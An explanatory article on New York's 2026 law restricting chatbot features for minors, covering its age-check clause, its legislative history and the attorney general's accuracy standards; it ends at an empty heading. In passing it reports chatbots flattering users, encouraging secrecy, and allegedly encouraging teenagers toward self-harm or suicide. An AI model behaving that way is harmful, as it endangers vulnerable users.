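# Age checks in New York's 2026 chatbot law and the objection that they fall on adults

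## New York's age-check and chatbot laws before 2026

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York law that restricts how chatbots may behave with children under 18. It adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lists a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery, claims to have emotions and encouragement to keep secrets (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The bill's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies the restriction to every user in the state. The business or person that provides the chatbot, called the operator, may switch these features on for a user only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor.

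Critics object that a law for children makes adults prove their age. The campaign site Reclaim The Net made this argument on 9 November 2026, and also argued that the law's list of restricted features is a speech code for software. Legislators took the age-check rule from a 2024 social media law. Between that law and the 2026 chatbot law, they passed another chatbot law that had no age-check rule.

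### What an age check is, and how it goes wrong

Age assurance is any method of finding out whether a user is an adult or a minor. There are three kinds. Age estimation judges likely age from a physical or behavioral trait, as a bartender does by glancing at a customer's face or software does by analyzing a selfie. Age inference uses other verified information. For example, someone who has held a mortgage for ten years is almost certainly an adult, and a website can reach the same conclusion from commercial records linked to an email address. Age verification confirms age from an identity document or official record, as a liquor store clerk does by reading the date of birth on a driver's license.

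Any age check can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance classes a minor as an adult, as when a bartender serves a tall 16-year-old. A false rejection classes an adult as a minor, as when the bartender turns away a round-faced 23-year-old. New York's regulations use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" for these errors, which is confusing because a "positive" result could mean that the person is let in or kept out.

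Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explained why in comments to the state's attorney general, *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. A face-scanning system gives only a most likely age, and the true age may be a few years higher or lower. To keep out people under 18, many companies therefore admit only those whose estimated age is 21 or more, which lets fewer 17-year-olds through but blocks more 19-year-olds. In a later guide, *Age Assurance Rules*, Winecoff and Cooper (2026) added that an age check only determines which rules apply to a user and is not itself a safety measure, so what those rules achieve must justify the check's burdens.

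A company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor when it knows this, not when it only has reason to suspect it. A shopkeeper has actual knowledge if a customer mentions turning fifteen last week, but not if the shopkeeper only notices a school backpack. A looser standard, constructive knowledge, also covers what a company should have worked out. American Action Forum's *Protecting Kids Online* gives the federal children's privacy law of 1998 as an example of an actual-knowledge standard, under which duties begin only when a service becomes aware that a user is a minor. On its own, such a standard gives a company little reason to check anyone's age and some reason not to ask.

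### The SAFE for Kids Act of 2024

The Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which Hochul signed in June 2024, became Article 45 of the General Business Law. It bars social media platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. The statute uses that term for a stream of posts that a platform selects for each user from data about that user. Minors can still use the platforms, but their feeds would consist of posts from accounts they follow, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Unveils Rules to Ban Addictive Social Media Feeds for Kids* (2025). The Act also bars platforms from sending minors notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees.

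The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation, as CBS News reported in *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul signs bill targeting addictive social media platforms*. A technology industry group was already arguing that the law would violate the First Amendment. Hochul called the approach "novel" but said the state had checked and believed it was constitutional. The dispute has since gone to court.

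The Act's ban on addictive feeds also affects adults because of how it is written. The New York State Senate's text of the Act defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the platform actually knows to be a minor. If the ban applied only to covered minors, a platform could comply by never asking users their age. Section 1501, *Prohibition of addictive feeds*, instead prohibits giving an addictive feed to any "covered user", which means any user in New York, unless the platform has used "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that the user is not a covered minor or has a parent's verifiable consent.

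The difference resembles that between two rules for a liquor store. A ban on selling to customers the clerk knows are underage lets the clerk avoid checking ages, while a ban on selling to anyone whose age the clerk has not checked means every customer must pass a check to buy. *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act*, published by Tech Policy Press, also notes that the act uses an actual-knowledge standard for who counts as a minor, yet requires platforms to apply the restrictions unless they have used a suitable method to establish age. A platform can avoid checking ages by dropping the personalized feed for everyone in the state. To keep the feed for adults, it must distinguish them from minors, which requires establishing adults' ages too.

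The law's design therefore places some burden on adults. The burden depends on the method, since looking up existing records is much less demanding for the user than scanning a passport. The legislature left the choice of methods to the attorney general, within limits. Her regulations had to set appropriate levels of accuracy and offer several methods, including at least one that either does not rely solely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the platform. She had to consider the cost and effectiveness of the available techniques, each platform's size, resources and audience, and the effect of the checks on users' "safety, utility, and experience". Platforms must delete the information they collect for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it, and may not use it for anything else. Legislative findings in the New York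 State Senate's print of an earlier version, S.7694-A, show that the sponsors expected a range of methods that all New Yorkers could use, none of which would rely solely on biometrics or require an identity document that many residents do not have.

Section 1501 also favors adults in doubtful cases. If a platform has used age-check methods that comply with the regulations and has not determined that a user is a minor, it must presume that the user is an adult unless it later gains actual knowledge to the contrary. On this reading, a 30-year-old woman whose check gives no result would get her feed. The clause also protects platforms, because if a compliant check fails to identify a 17-year-old as a minor, the platform is not liable until it learns that the user is one.

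The protection begins only after the platform has used a compliant method, and the attorney general decides what compliance requires. If her regulations demanded three attempts by different methods before a platform could stop, the 30-year-old would have to go through all three. If they treated a borderline face scan as a finding that the user is a minor, the presumption would not help that user.

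### The proposed rules of September 2025

Attorney General Letitia James published proposed rules on 15 September 2025. (Her office issued the final version on 28 July 2026, effective 25 January 2027, as Inside Privacy reported in *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*.) The proposal drew attention well beyond New York because it put numbers on accuracy, which the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, for one, does not. Biometric Update, a trade news site, set out the ceilings on false acceptance in *New York's proposed age assurance rules 'clearest and smartest' to emerge*:

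| Age of the minor | Highest share that a method may wrongly class as adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

Out of 1,000 17-year-olds with a conclusive result, as many as 150 could pass as adults, compared with 20 out of 1,000 14-year-olds. The allowed error rose with age because it is far easier to tell a ten-year-old from an adult, by face or by records, than someone a few months short of 18. Each method also had to detect at least 98 percent of attempts to cheat it, and an accredited independent body had to certify it every year. The proposal centered on inferring age from an email address, estimating it from a face, and verifying it with a government document.

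Companies that sell age checks welcomed the proposal. Robin Tombs, the chief executive of Yoti, which offers facial age estimation, called it "by far the clearest and smartest set of age checking regulations". His praise deserves some caution because Yoti stood to gain customers. The attorney general's office stated that the market already had a robust variety of highly accurate products. That claim also deserves some caution, since the proposal's accuracy measures mostly concerned minors.

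Rescorla and Cooper's main point to the attorney general was that the proposal capped the share of minors whom a method could let through but not the share of adults it could turn away. Another standard, the "total accuracy minimum", was supposed to guarantee at least one method that "virtually all users" could complete. It limited the combined total of false acceptances and inconclusive results, but not wrongful rejections of adults. A system that returned an age for every selfie could therefore still meet the standard even if it estimated that a third of 20-year-olds were 17.

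The attorney general's office had argued that a limit on false rejections was unnecessary because platforms want adults to get through and will make sure they do. That is plausible for a company whose revenue depends on the feed. Rescorla and Cooper replied that every additional method costs money and adds complexity, so a platform may decide that the last few percent of adults are not worth the trouble. Judging by the numbers they collected, this could affect more than a few people. Figures from the vendor Verifymy implied that email-based inference fails for 11 to 25 percent of people aged 18 to 29, depending on age and sex, and a 2020 survey suggested that 4 to 15 percent of that age group had no valid government photo ID. An adult who fails one check can try another, so the share who fail every check must be smaller than the share who fail any single one, but nobody knew how much smaller.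 Rescorla and Cooper proposed a limit on the share of adults who cannot prove their age by any method on offer, though they conceded that there was too little evidence to choose the number.

They also objected to the 98 percent target for catching cheats. Some of the most common ways around an age check don't involve fooling a camera, such as using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a computer in Albany appear to be in Ohio. To detect this reliably, a platform may have to collect precise location data from everyone's device, so a rule aimed at evasive teenagers would also reduce the privacy of honest adults.

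Another asymmetry was that a platform could more easily use information it already had to identify a minor than to identify an adult. A minor's own statement of age could give a platform actual knowledge, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* (2025). But before a platform could rely on, say, the age of an account to conclude that its owner was over 18, it had to put that inference through the full certification process. Every user also counted as a minor until a check showed otherwise, so an adult who ignored the request for a selfie would keep the account but lose the personalized feed.

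### Features off by default

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, supports age checks in principle and has filed court briefs defending a similar California law. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), sent to the attorney general on 1 December 2025, proposed that platforms turn the regulated features off by default for all users, including adults. A platform would check someone's age only when that person asked to turn on the personalized feed or the nighttime notifications. Alternatively, a platform that asked for age on entry would have to let people skip the question and immediately use the minors' version until they chose to take the check.

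EPIC gave two reasons. Fewer people would hand over a selfie or a document, because those content with the plain version would never have to. Everyone would also have full access to the rest of the platform, including everything that other users post, which in EPIC's view would weaken the constitutional arguments against the law. To reduce the use of selfies and documents further, EPIC asked that platforms be allowed to infer adulthood from data they already hold, provided that the attorney general approves the data and the method. It did not want users' own declarations that they are adults to count, since so many minors would claim the same.

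The proposal only partly answers the complaint about adults. Nobody would have to prove their age to read or post, but an adult who wants the restricted feature would still face the check, so the default doesn't help them. This matters more when the feature provides more of the product's value. The restricted feature is fairly easy to separate from the rest of a social media feed, because the platform can show the same posts in a different order or show posts from fewer accounts. Separating features is harder with a chatbot. Memory of earlier conversations could be turned on or off in a settings menu, but flattery and expressions of opinion occur throughout the replies.

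EPIC also objected to the proposed definition of "delete", which included removing the identifying details from a record and keeping the rest. It cited research in which such records could be traced to individuals, and wanted deletion to mean destroying the data. It also opposed a provision that let platforms keep a user's estimated age with the user's consent.

### Article 47, the companion law of 2025

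While the attorney general was drafting, the legislature passed a chatbot law, Article 47 of the General Business Law. New York enacted it on 9 May 2025 as part of its budget, and it took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers "AI companions", systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires that such a system remember earlier sessions to personalize the exchange, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A product must do all three to meet the definition, which excludes customer service bots, internal business tools and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

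Companies that offer AI companions must maintain a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. Assemblymember Alex Bores told WSKG (2025), a public broadcaster, that the reminder interrupts the process by which some people develop feelings for software. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

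Article 47 requires no age check. Its text does not mention minors, and it defines a user as any person in the state who uses an AI companion for personal purposes. A 50-year-old gets the same three-hour reminder as a 14-year-old, so a company has no reason to check their ages, and the only burden on the adult is a sentence on a screen. Age checks become necessary only when a law lets adults use a product that minors may not.

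Because Article 47 required the same notice for every user, it could not keep simulated relationships away from children while leaving them available to adults. The law's definition also left unclear whether it covered general-purpose assistants, which their makers market for work but many people use for companionship. California passed a similar law in October 2025, with some additional protections for minors, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

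### The deaths and lawsuits behind the push for more

When Article 47 passed, lawmakers were already speaking of minors who had become emotionally dependent on a bot, WSKG reported. In November 2025, as the law came into force, Hochul warned AI companies in an open letter that young people who turn to AI for friendship without adequate safeguards risk "poor social development and dire outcomes". James spoke of people whom bots had encouraged to hurt themselves or take their own lives, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

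The news site AlgeriaTech reported that in January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots in dangerous and sometimes fatal ways. They included a widely reported case from Florida. A settlement ends a case without a court finding on what caused a death, so these agreements do not establish that the chatbots were responsible. That month, Kentucky's attorney general also filed what was reportedly the first lawsuit by a state against a companion chatbot company, according to Nelson Mullins.

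In support of the 2026 bill, which he sponsored in the Assembly, Bores cited the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. Raine's family alleges that his interactions with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, led to his death, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Article 48 as signed covers both general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and products sold as companions. In October 2026, the month Hochul signed Article 48, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws.

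## How the chatbot bill's age clause was written, January to June 2026

Governor Hochul announced her own proposals on age checks and chatbots on 5 January 2026, in a statement that Rubin (2026) reposted in *Governor Hochul Announces Proposals to Protect Kids Online, Restrict AI Chatbots*. She asked the legislature to extend age verification to online gaming platforms, give children's accounts the strictest privacy settings, let parents limit spending, and disable some chatbot features for children on social media platforms. The plan covered chatbots only as features built into such platforms. Its main target was Roblox, a gaming platform with millions of users under 16. Attorney General James accused Roblox of letting predators send explicit messages to children, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul targets Roblox, kid-focused platforms in renewed push for online child safety*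 (2026).

New York governors often attach favored policies to the state budget, as Hochul did here. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Targets Big Tech’s Influence on Children* (2026) reported that her $260 billion budget proposal would have required Roblox, the messaging platform Discord and others to use strict methods to check users' ages.

### The Safe by Design Act

The budget the legislature passed in May included a version of this plan, the Safe by Design Act. Its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, announced this in *Sen. Gounardes’ Proposal to Protect Kids Online Included in State Budget* (2026). The Act became Article 45-B of the General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Article 48.

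Section 1540, *Privacy by default and parental approvals* (2026), bars platforms from offering an "integrated AI companion" to any New York user before conducting age assurance on that user. The companion stays off for minors unless a parent turns it on. Adults who want to use it must also go through an age check, as they must for the personalized feed under the SAFE for Kids Act.

The Act covers few chatbots. Section 1539, *Definitions* (2026), uses Article 47's narrow definition of "AI companion" and applies only when the companion is part of a platform that minors use. The platform must also have user profiles, private messages, and either shared posts or online games with in-game purchases. Game characters are exempt if they keep to the fiction. For example, a shopkeeper in a fantasy game may discuss the price of a sword with a 12-year-old but may not ask about school. The Act does not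 cover a chatbot on its own website with no profiles or messages between users. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, welcomed the Act on 27 May but pointed out that it reached only "selected platforms". It urged lawmakers to pass a separate chatbot bill before the legislative session ended.

The Act also lets the attorney general write regulations for checking ages. Until she does, platforms must use the methods allowed by the SAFE for Kids Act and its regulations. If those regulations are not in effect either, platforms must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data, and they must offer users more than one method. Almost the same words appeared in the chatbot bill a few days later.

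### Three versions of S.9051

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the chatbot bill, S.9051, on 27 January. She had developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to her announcement, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Assemblymember Bores introduced the Assembly's version on 3 March. Two Senate committees approved the bill 7–0 and 20–0, and its sponsors amended it on 11 May and 1 June, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (*Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe*, 2026).

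There are three Senate texts: the original, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026); version A, which has the same title; and version B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). Under all three, an operator may provide the restricted features to a New York user only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has determined this by methods permissible under the SAFE for Kids Act. The bill therefore made adults' access conditional on an age check from the start, and the amendments changed only the provisions around that rule.

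| | Original, 27 January | Version A, 11 May | Version B, 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated product | "Advanced chatbot" | "Advanced chatbot" | "Covered AI companion" |
| Age-check methods the operator must offer | At least one that does not rely solely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator | Same as the original | While regulations are not in effect, more than one, including one that does not rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator |
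| User's own statement of age | No rule | No rule | While regulations are not in effect, counts only if the user claims to be a minor |
| Who may sue | Injured individuals and the attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Chatbot calling itself "I" or "me" | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Customer service chatbots | Exempt | Exempt if they only answer prompts and cannot leave their topic | Exempt if they cannot leave their topic |
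| Efficiency, research and technical tools | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if they cannot leave their topic |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

### The age clause

The original bill and version A left nearly everything about age checks to the regulations under the SAFE for Kids Act. That was risky because those regulations were still only proposed in mid-2026, according to Ungovr's *New York* (2026), a tracker of online safety laws. If the bill had taken effect before the regulations did, operators would have had to use permissible methods without any rule identifying which methods were permissible. A cautious company might then have switched off the restricted features for everyone, including adults.

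Version B added a fallback standard that applies to the extent that regulations are not in effect. The SAFE rules take effect 24 days after Article 48. Under the fallback standard, the operator must use a reasonable age assurance method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data, and must give users a choice of methods.

The new wording is better for adults in some ways and worse in others. They get at least two methods instead of one. The new wording also drops the word "solely". Under the earlier text, a check that combined a driver's license with a selfie could have qualified because it did not rely "solely" on government ID. Under version B, relying on government ID at all means that the check must keep the user anonymous to the operator, or the operator must offer another method.

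On the other hand, version B ruled out the easiest way for adults to show their age, which is to state it. An operator may rely on a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The Safe by Design Act is stricter and does not let platforms rely on either statement. Version B also made the guarantee of an alternative to ID temporary. The guarantee bound operators permanently in the earlier texts, but under version B it lapses once regulations are in effect, and adults then depend on the similar guarantee in the SAFE for Kids Act.

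The sponsors described the guarantee as stronger than it was. Gonzalez's announcement stated that operators could not make users share government ID. According to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), a machine-written summary of the session, members asked during the Assembly debate how companies could identify minors without such documents, and Bores answered that at least one method could not rely on them. But every version of the clause contains an "or" that lets an operator meet the requirement with a passport scan, as long as an outside company does the scanning and reports only that the user is an adult, so that the operator never learns who the user is. The wording therefore doesn't guarantee that an adult without valid ID can pass the check, and Rescorla and Cooper found a fair number of such adults among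 people under 30.

### A new name for the same product

On 1 June the bill's term "advanced chatbot" became "covered AI companion". The definition barely changed and still covered ChatGPT, although the new name suggests a product sold as a friend or a partner. Both terms mean a generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Version B adds only that the term includes, but is not limited to, AI companions as Article 47 describes them.

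The word "companion" has misled some readers about the bill's scope. *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, a summary by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, described the bill's duties as falling on "companion chatbot operators". The confusion is likely to grow in January, when the Safe by Design Act and Article 48 both take effect. One defines an AI companion as a system built to simulate a relationship, while the other defines a "covered AI companion" as nearly any chatbot that can hold a conversation.

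Version B's exemptions narrowed the bill somewhat. The new exemption covers efficiency, research and technical assistance, like a similar one in Article 47. But Article 47 lets a company point to how it designed and marketed the product, while version B requires the chatbot to be unable to respond on other topics. An airline's assistant that can discuss only bookings is exempt, but a coding assistant that will also talk about a breakup is not, regardless of how its maker advertises it. Version B also dropped state and local agencies from the exemption for internal systems, which now mentions only business entities.

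The list of restricted features, which determines what adults lose if they skip the age check, also changed. The original bill restricted flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. Version A and later versions restrict all flattery. Version B removed one restriction, on outputs that promote or facilitate substantial physical harm to other people.

### The end of private lawsuits

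The original bill would have let anyone injured by a violation sue for damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. Version A removed these provisions on 11 May. Only the attorney general can now enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, unchanged from January.

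The change took away a right to sue that families might have wanted. It may also reduce the pressure on operators to demand more proof of age from adults than the law requires, since a company that could be sued by any injured teenager's parents would have had good reason to turn away anyone who looked young.

### The Business Council's objections

The Business Council of New York State, an employers' lobby, opposed the bill in a memo that Bloomberg Government dated to 9 May, two days before version A. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The council complained that the definition of an advanced chatbot covered homework tutors, language-learning apps, coding assistants and voice assistants, none of which posed the dangers of a companion chatbot. Under the ban on first-person pronouns,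 a shopping assistant would have counted as unsafe if it said, "I found three options for you."

Version A addressed two of these complaints by dropping the pronoun rule and the private lawsuits. Version B addressed a third, the memo's objection that the bill made developers and cloud companies liable for products they did not control. This version removed developers from the definition of a responsible party and limited operators to those who provide the chatbot to a user, where the earlier texts had also covered anyone who did so "indirectly". A company that only licenses its model to others now appears to be outside the law, unless it owns or is affiliated with the operator. The law still covers OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT itself.

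The new exemption for single-purpose tools partly addressed the complaint about scope. An algebra tutor that can discuss only algebra might qualify as technical assistance, but a homework helper that takes questions on any subject would not. The Council had requested an educational exemption, a chance to correct violations before a penalty, a defense for chatbots that disclose they are AI, and more time to see how Article 47 worked, but none of these requests succeeded. The bill also kept the 12-hour limit on using personal information and the attorney general's power to add features to the list.

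On age checks, version B moved further from what the Council wanted. The Council had already argued in its memo, as Reclaim The Net would in November, that the bill put all users, "including adults", behind an age verification wall and obliged companies to collect sensitive data about them. The Council also called the bill self-contradictory because it defined a covered minor by actual knowledge but required checks on everyone. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, uses actual knowledge without universal checks.

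The bill copies the design of the SAFE for Kids Act, in which the two elements work together, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. The law firm Fox Rothschild concluded that version B uses actual-knowledge language but "effectively shifts the burden toward affirmative age assurance". Still, the Council was right about the practical effect on adults, although the check is required only for the restricted features, not the whole chatbot.

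Its claim that the bill effectively bans minors depends on the same distinction. The bill lets a 14-year-old use any chatbot whose restricted features are off. If an operator cannot reliably stop its chatbot from flattering people or offering opinions, the only safe course is to keep the 14-year-old out. Bores accepted that outcome. According to Citizen Portal, he told the Assembly that companies unable to make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children.

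### The supporters' case

Supporters disputed the charge that the bill covered too much. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet for legislators, reported that in 2025 nearly three-quarters of teenagers said they had used AI companions, and one in three found the interactions as satisfying as those with real friends. The group argued that even more teenagers used general-purpose chatbots that could do the same harm. A student who starts with homework and moves on to personal troubles is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend, and a law limited to products sold as companions would not cover the chatbot that student uses.

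This is a good reason for a broad definition, but the survey figures measure use and teenagers' own impressions, not how often use leads to harm. The fact sheet's evidence of harm came from individual cases, pending lawsuits and the group's own tests, in which chatbots readily produced explicit sexual content and dangerous advice. In Gonzalez's announcement, James spoke of "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose too many children to inappropriate and dangerous content.

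Supporters said much less about the burden on adults. The fact sheet called the age checks "privacy protective" and noted that the attorney general could develop them further. It did not discuss what an adult would have to hand over, or what would happen to an adult who failed the check. Those questions went to the attorney general along with the rest of the rulemaking.

### The June votes

The Senate passed version B unanimously on Thursday, 4 June, and the Assembly voted the next day, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. Bloomberg Government reported that the Assembly's vote was also unanimous. Age checks were by then familiar in Albany. *Senator Gallivan's Votes for June 3 & 4, 2026* (Ranney, 2026) lists the chatbot bill among the Senate's approvals, alongside a bill requiring age assurance on sports betting platforms. Senator Patrick Gallivan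 voted for the chatbot bill but opposed another bill on the list, which would regulate how private companies collect face scans and other biometric data, because he considered it too costly for business.

Common Sense Media (2026) credited the result to more than a year of work, including two lobbying days that brought dozens of parents and partner groups to the capital, and thanked Adam Raine's mother, Maria, for speaking out. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said more than 20 organizations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed the bill. It asked Hochul to sign the bill "as passed". This wording mattered because, as MultiState explained, a New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill's language through chapter amendments even after the legislature adjourns. Hochul's office promised only to review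 the bill, and she had until the end of the year to decide.

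## The attorney general's standards for age checks, July 2026

While the chatbot bill awaited Hochul's decision, Attorney General James finished the rules that its age clause relied on. Her office first asked for public comments in August 2024 and released the final SAFE rules on 28 July 2026. They form Part 700 of Title 13 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations and take effect 180 days after publication, on 25 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act implementing rules*.

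The rules apply to a social media platform if its monthly active users spend at least 20 percent of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy. That test does not apply to chatbots, because Article 48 separately defines the products it covers and takes only the permitted age-check methods from these rules.

### From the first check to an appeal

A 24-year-old woman in Buffalo who wants the personalized feed on a covered platform has to take an age check. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) described this as a duty to verify users who claim to be over 17. Someone who admits to being 15 gets the minors' version without one.

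The platform chooses the method. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a selfie, a short video and a voice recording as examples of age estimation. For age inference, the platform could use a user's past activity on its service, or information linked to a validated email address or phone number. For age verification, it could ask for a driver's license or a passport. EPIC had asked for methods that use data platforms already hold, but any such method must still pass certification.

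An email check requires little from the user. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, quoted Andy Lulham, chief operating officer of the age-check company Verifymy, who said the software only checks the address against the records of companies such as lenders and utilities and does not read anyone's messages.

A platform that accepts government ID must also offer a method that does not need it. It must accept foreign documents as well as American ones, explain each method and what happens to the data, and avoid designs that discourage people from finishing the check, according to *New York's SAFE for Kids Act* by PRIVO, which sells age-check and parental consent services. Otherwise, operators generally do not have to offer more than one method, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (September 2026)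 says. A platform could rely on face scans alone, even for people who would rather give an email address. Article 48's fallback standard, by contrast, requires a choice of methods.

If the check finds that the woman is an adult, she gets the feed. If it classes her as a minor, she can appeal, and at least one way of appealing must not require government ID. If the result is inconclusive, perhaps because a selfie is blurry or an email address has no history, the platform moves on to its next method, if it has one. If every method is inconclusive, the platform can treat her as an adult unless it has actual knowledge that she is a minor. According to PRIVO, at least one of those methods must also meet the "total accuracy minimum", the standard that Rescorla and Cooper criticized in the proposal.

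Refusing a method does not count as getting an inconclusive result. A platform might offer a woman a face scan and an ID check, and the scan might fail because of poor lighting. If she then uploads her passport and the software cannot read it, both methods are inconclusive and she counts as an adult. If she declines to upload it, she is not presumed to be an adult and has to appeal. Someone without ID is probably in the same position. Under the proposed rules, which Rescorla and Cooper quoted, a result was inconclusive only after the user had supplied everything the platform asked for.

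Another difficulty arises if a company admits only people whose estimated age is at least 21 and a scan puts a young adult's age at 20. Rescorla and Cooper found the proposal unclear on whether such a result meant "minor" or "inconclusive", although its examples pointed to "minor". They asked for it to count as inconclusive. The difference matters a lot to young adults, because an inconclusive result brings them closer to the presumption, while those found to be minors can only appeal.

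A platform must let users update their age classification when they turn 18. It may also change a user's classification from adult to minor, and it must keep monthly counts of how often it does so.

A minor who wants the personalized feed can ask for a parent's consent, and the parent must pass an age check before giving it. At least one way of consenting must generally work without government ID. Rescorla and Cooper had pointed out that the consent methods already approved under federal children's privacy law establish only that some adult claims to be the parent.

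### The ceilings on false acceptance

The final rules keep the accuracy limits from the 2025 proposal, as Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* reported. The last column shows each percentage as a number of children.

| Age of the minor | Highest share that a method may wrongly class as adults | Most who may pass, out of 1,000 with a conclusive result |
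|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 10 |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 20 |
| 16 | 8% | 80 |
| 17 | 15% | 150 |

If 1,000 users aged 16 and 1,000 aged 17 took the same check, the method could pass as many as 230 of them as adults and still comply. Winecoff and Cooper wrote that the right balance in an age-check rule depends on the harm it addresses and the type of service, and they named social media and AI chatbots as separate examples. The attorney general's office chose these numbers for a feed that minors can replace with a chronological one, and they may or may not suit a chatbot that encourages a child to keep secrets. Legislators voted in June to borrow the methods, before the numbers were final.

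The ceilings don't count users who refuse to supply data or whose results are inconclusive. If 400 of the 1,000 seventeen-year-olds got no clear answer, the 15 percent ceiling would apply to the other 600, and 90 of them could pass. On its own, this exclusion would create a large loophole, because an email lookup finds no mortgage or credit card for most 17-year-olds. Nearly all their results might be inconclusive, and the presumption of adulthood would then let them in.

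The total accuracy minimum, which in the proposal counted both inconclusive results and false acceptances, is meant to prevent this. An email lookup that was inconclusive for 900 of 1,000 seventeen-year-olds would far exceed the limit of 150. A face scan that wrongly admitted 110 and was inconclusive for 30 would stay within the limit, with a total of 140. The presumption applies only after a method that meets this minimum has also been inconclusive, so few teenagers could get in that way.

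More minors can get through the whole process than the error rate for any single method suggests. For example, 17-year-olds whom the face scan rejects might be able to appeal by a second method, which also wrongly admits 15 percent. If all of them appeal and the two methods' errors are unrelated, the scan admits 150 of 1,000 and the appeal admits about 128 of the remaining 850, for a total of roughly 278. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warned that methods that each meet the requirements can still perform poorly in combination, and it recommended that future rules set standards for a platform's methods taken together.

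An overall limit can also hide differences between groups. The NYC Health Department (2025) supported the general design of the proposal but worried that false acceptance rates might vary widely by sex, ethnicity and image quality. A method that wrongly admitted 4 percent of 16-year-old girls and 12 percent of 16-year-old boys would average 8 percent in an evenly split test group, which is the limit.

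### Certification and the 98 percent threshold

An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. It measures false acceptances, false rejections and inconclusive results, and examines how the company encrypts, separates and deletes the data it collects, according to Inside Privacy.

The strictest limit allows a method to wrongly admit no more than 0.1 percent of children aged 7 and under. To be 95 percent confident that a method meets this limit, testers need about 3,000 children in that age group, even if the method makes no mistakes. Rescorla and Cooper criticized the proposal for tying sample sizes to New York's population, which barely affects a test's precision. They asked for a stated margin of error instead.

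The method must also detect at least 98 percent of attempts to cheat it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objected, as Rescorla and Cooper had in 2025, that such a percentage means little without an agreed set of cheating techniques. If a tester tried 98 printed photographs and two good deepfakes, a method that caught every photograph but neither deepfake would score 98 percent. The Institute would prefer that companies show they have taken appropriate steps against the most common techniques. A company can also raise its detection rate by treating anything unusual as cheating, but it would then turn away more honest people, including adults.

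### Adults whom the check rejects

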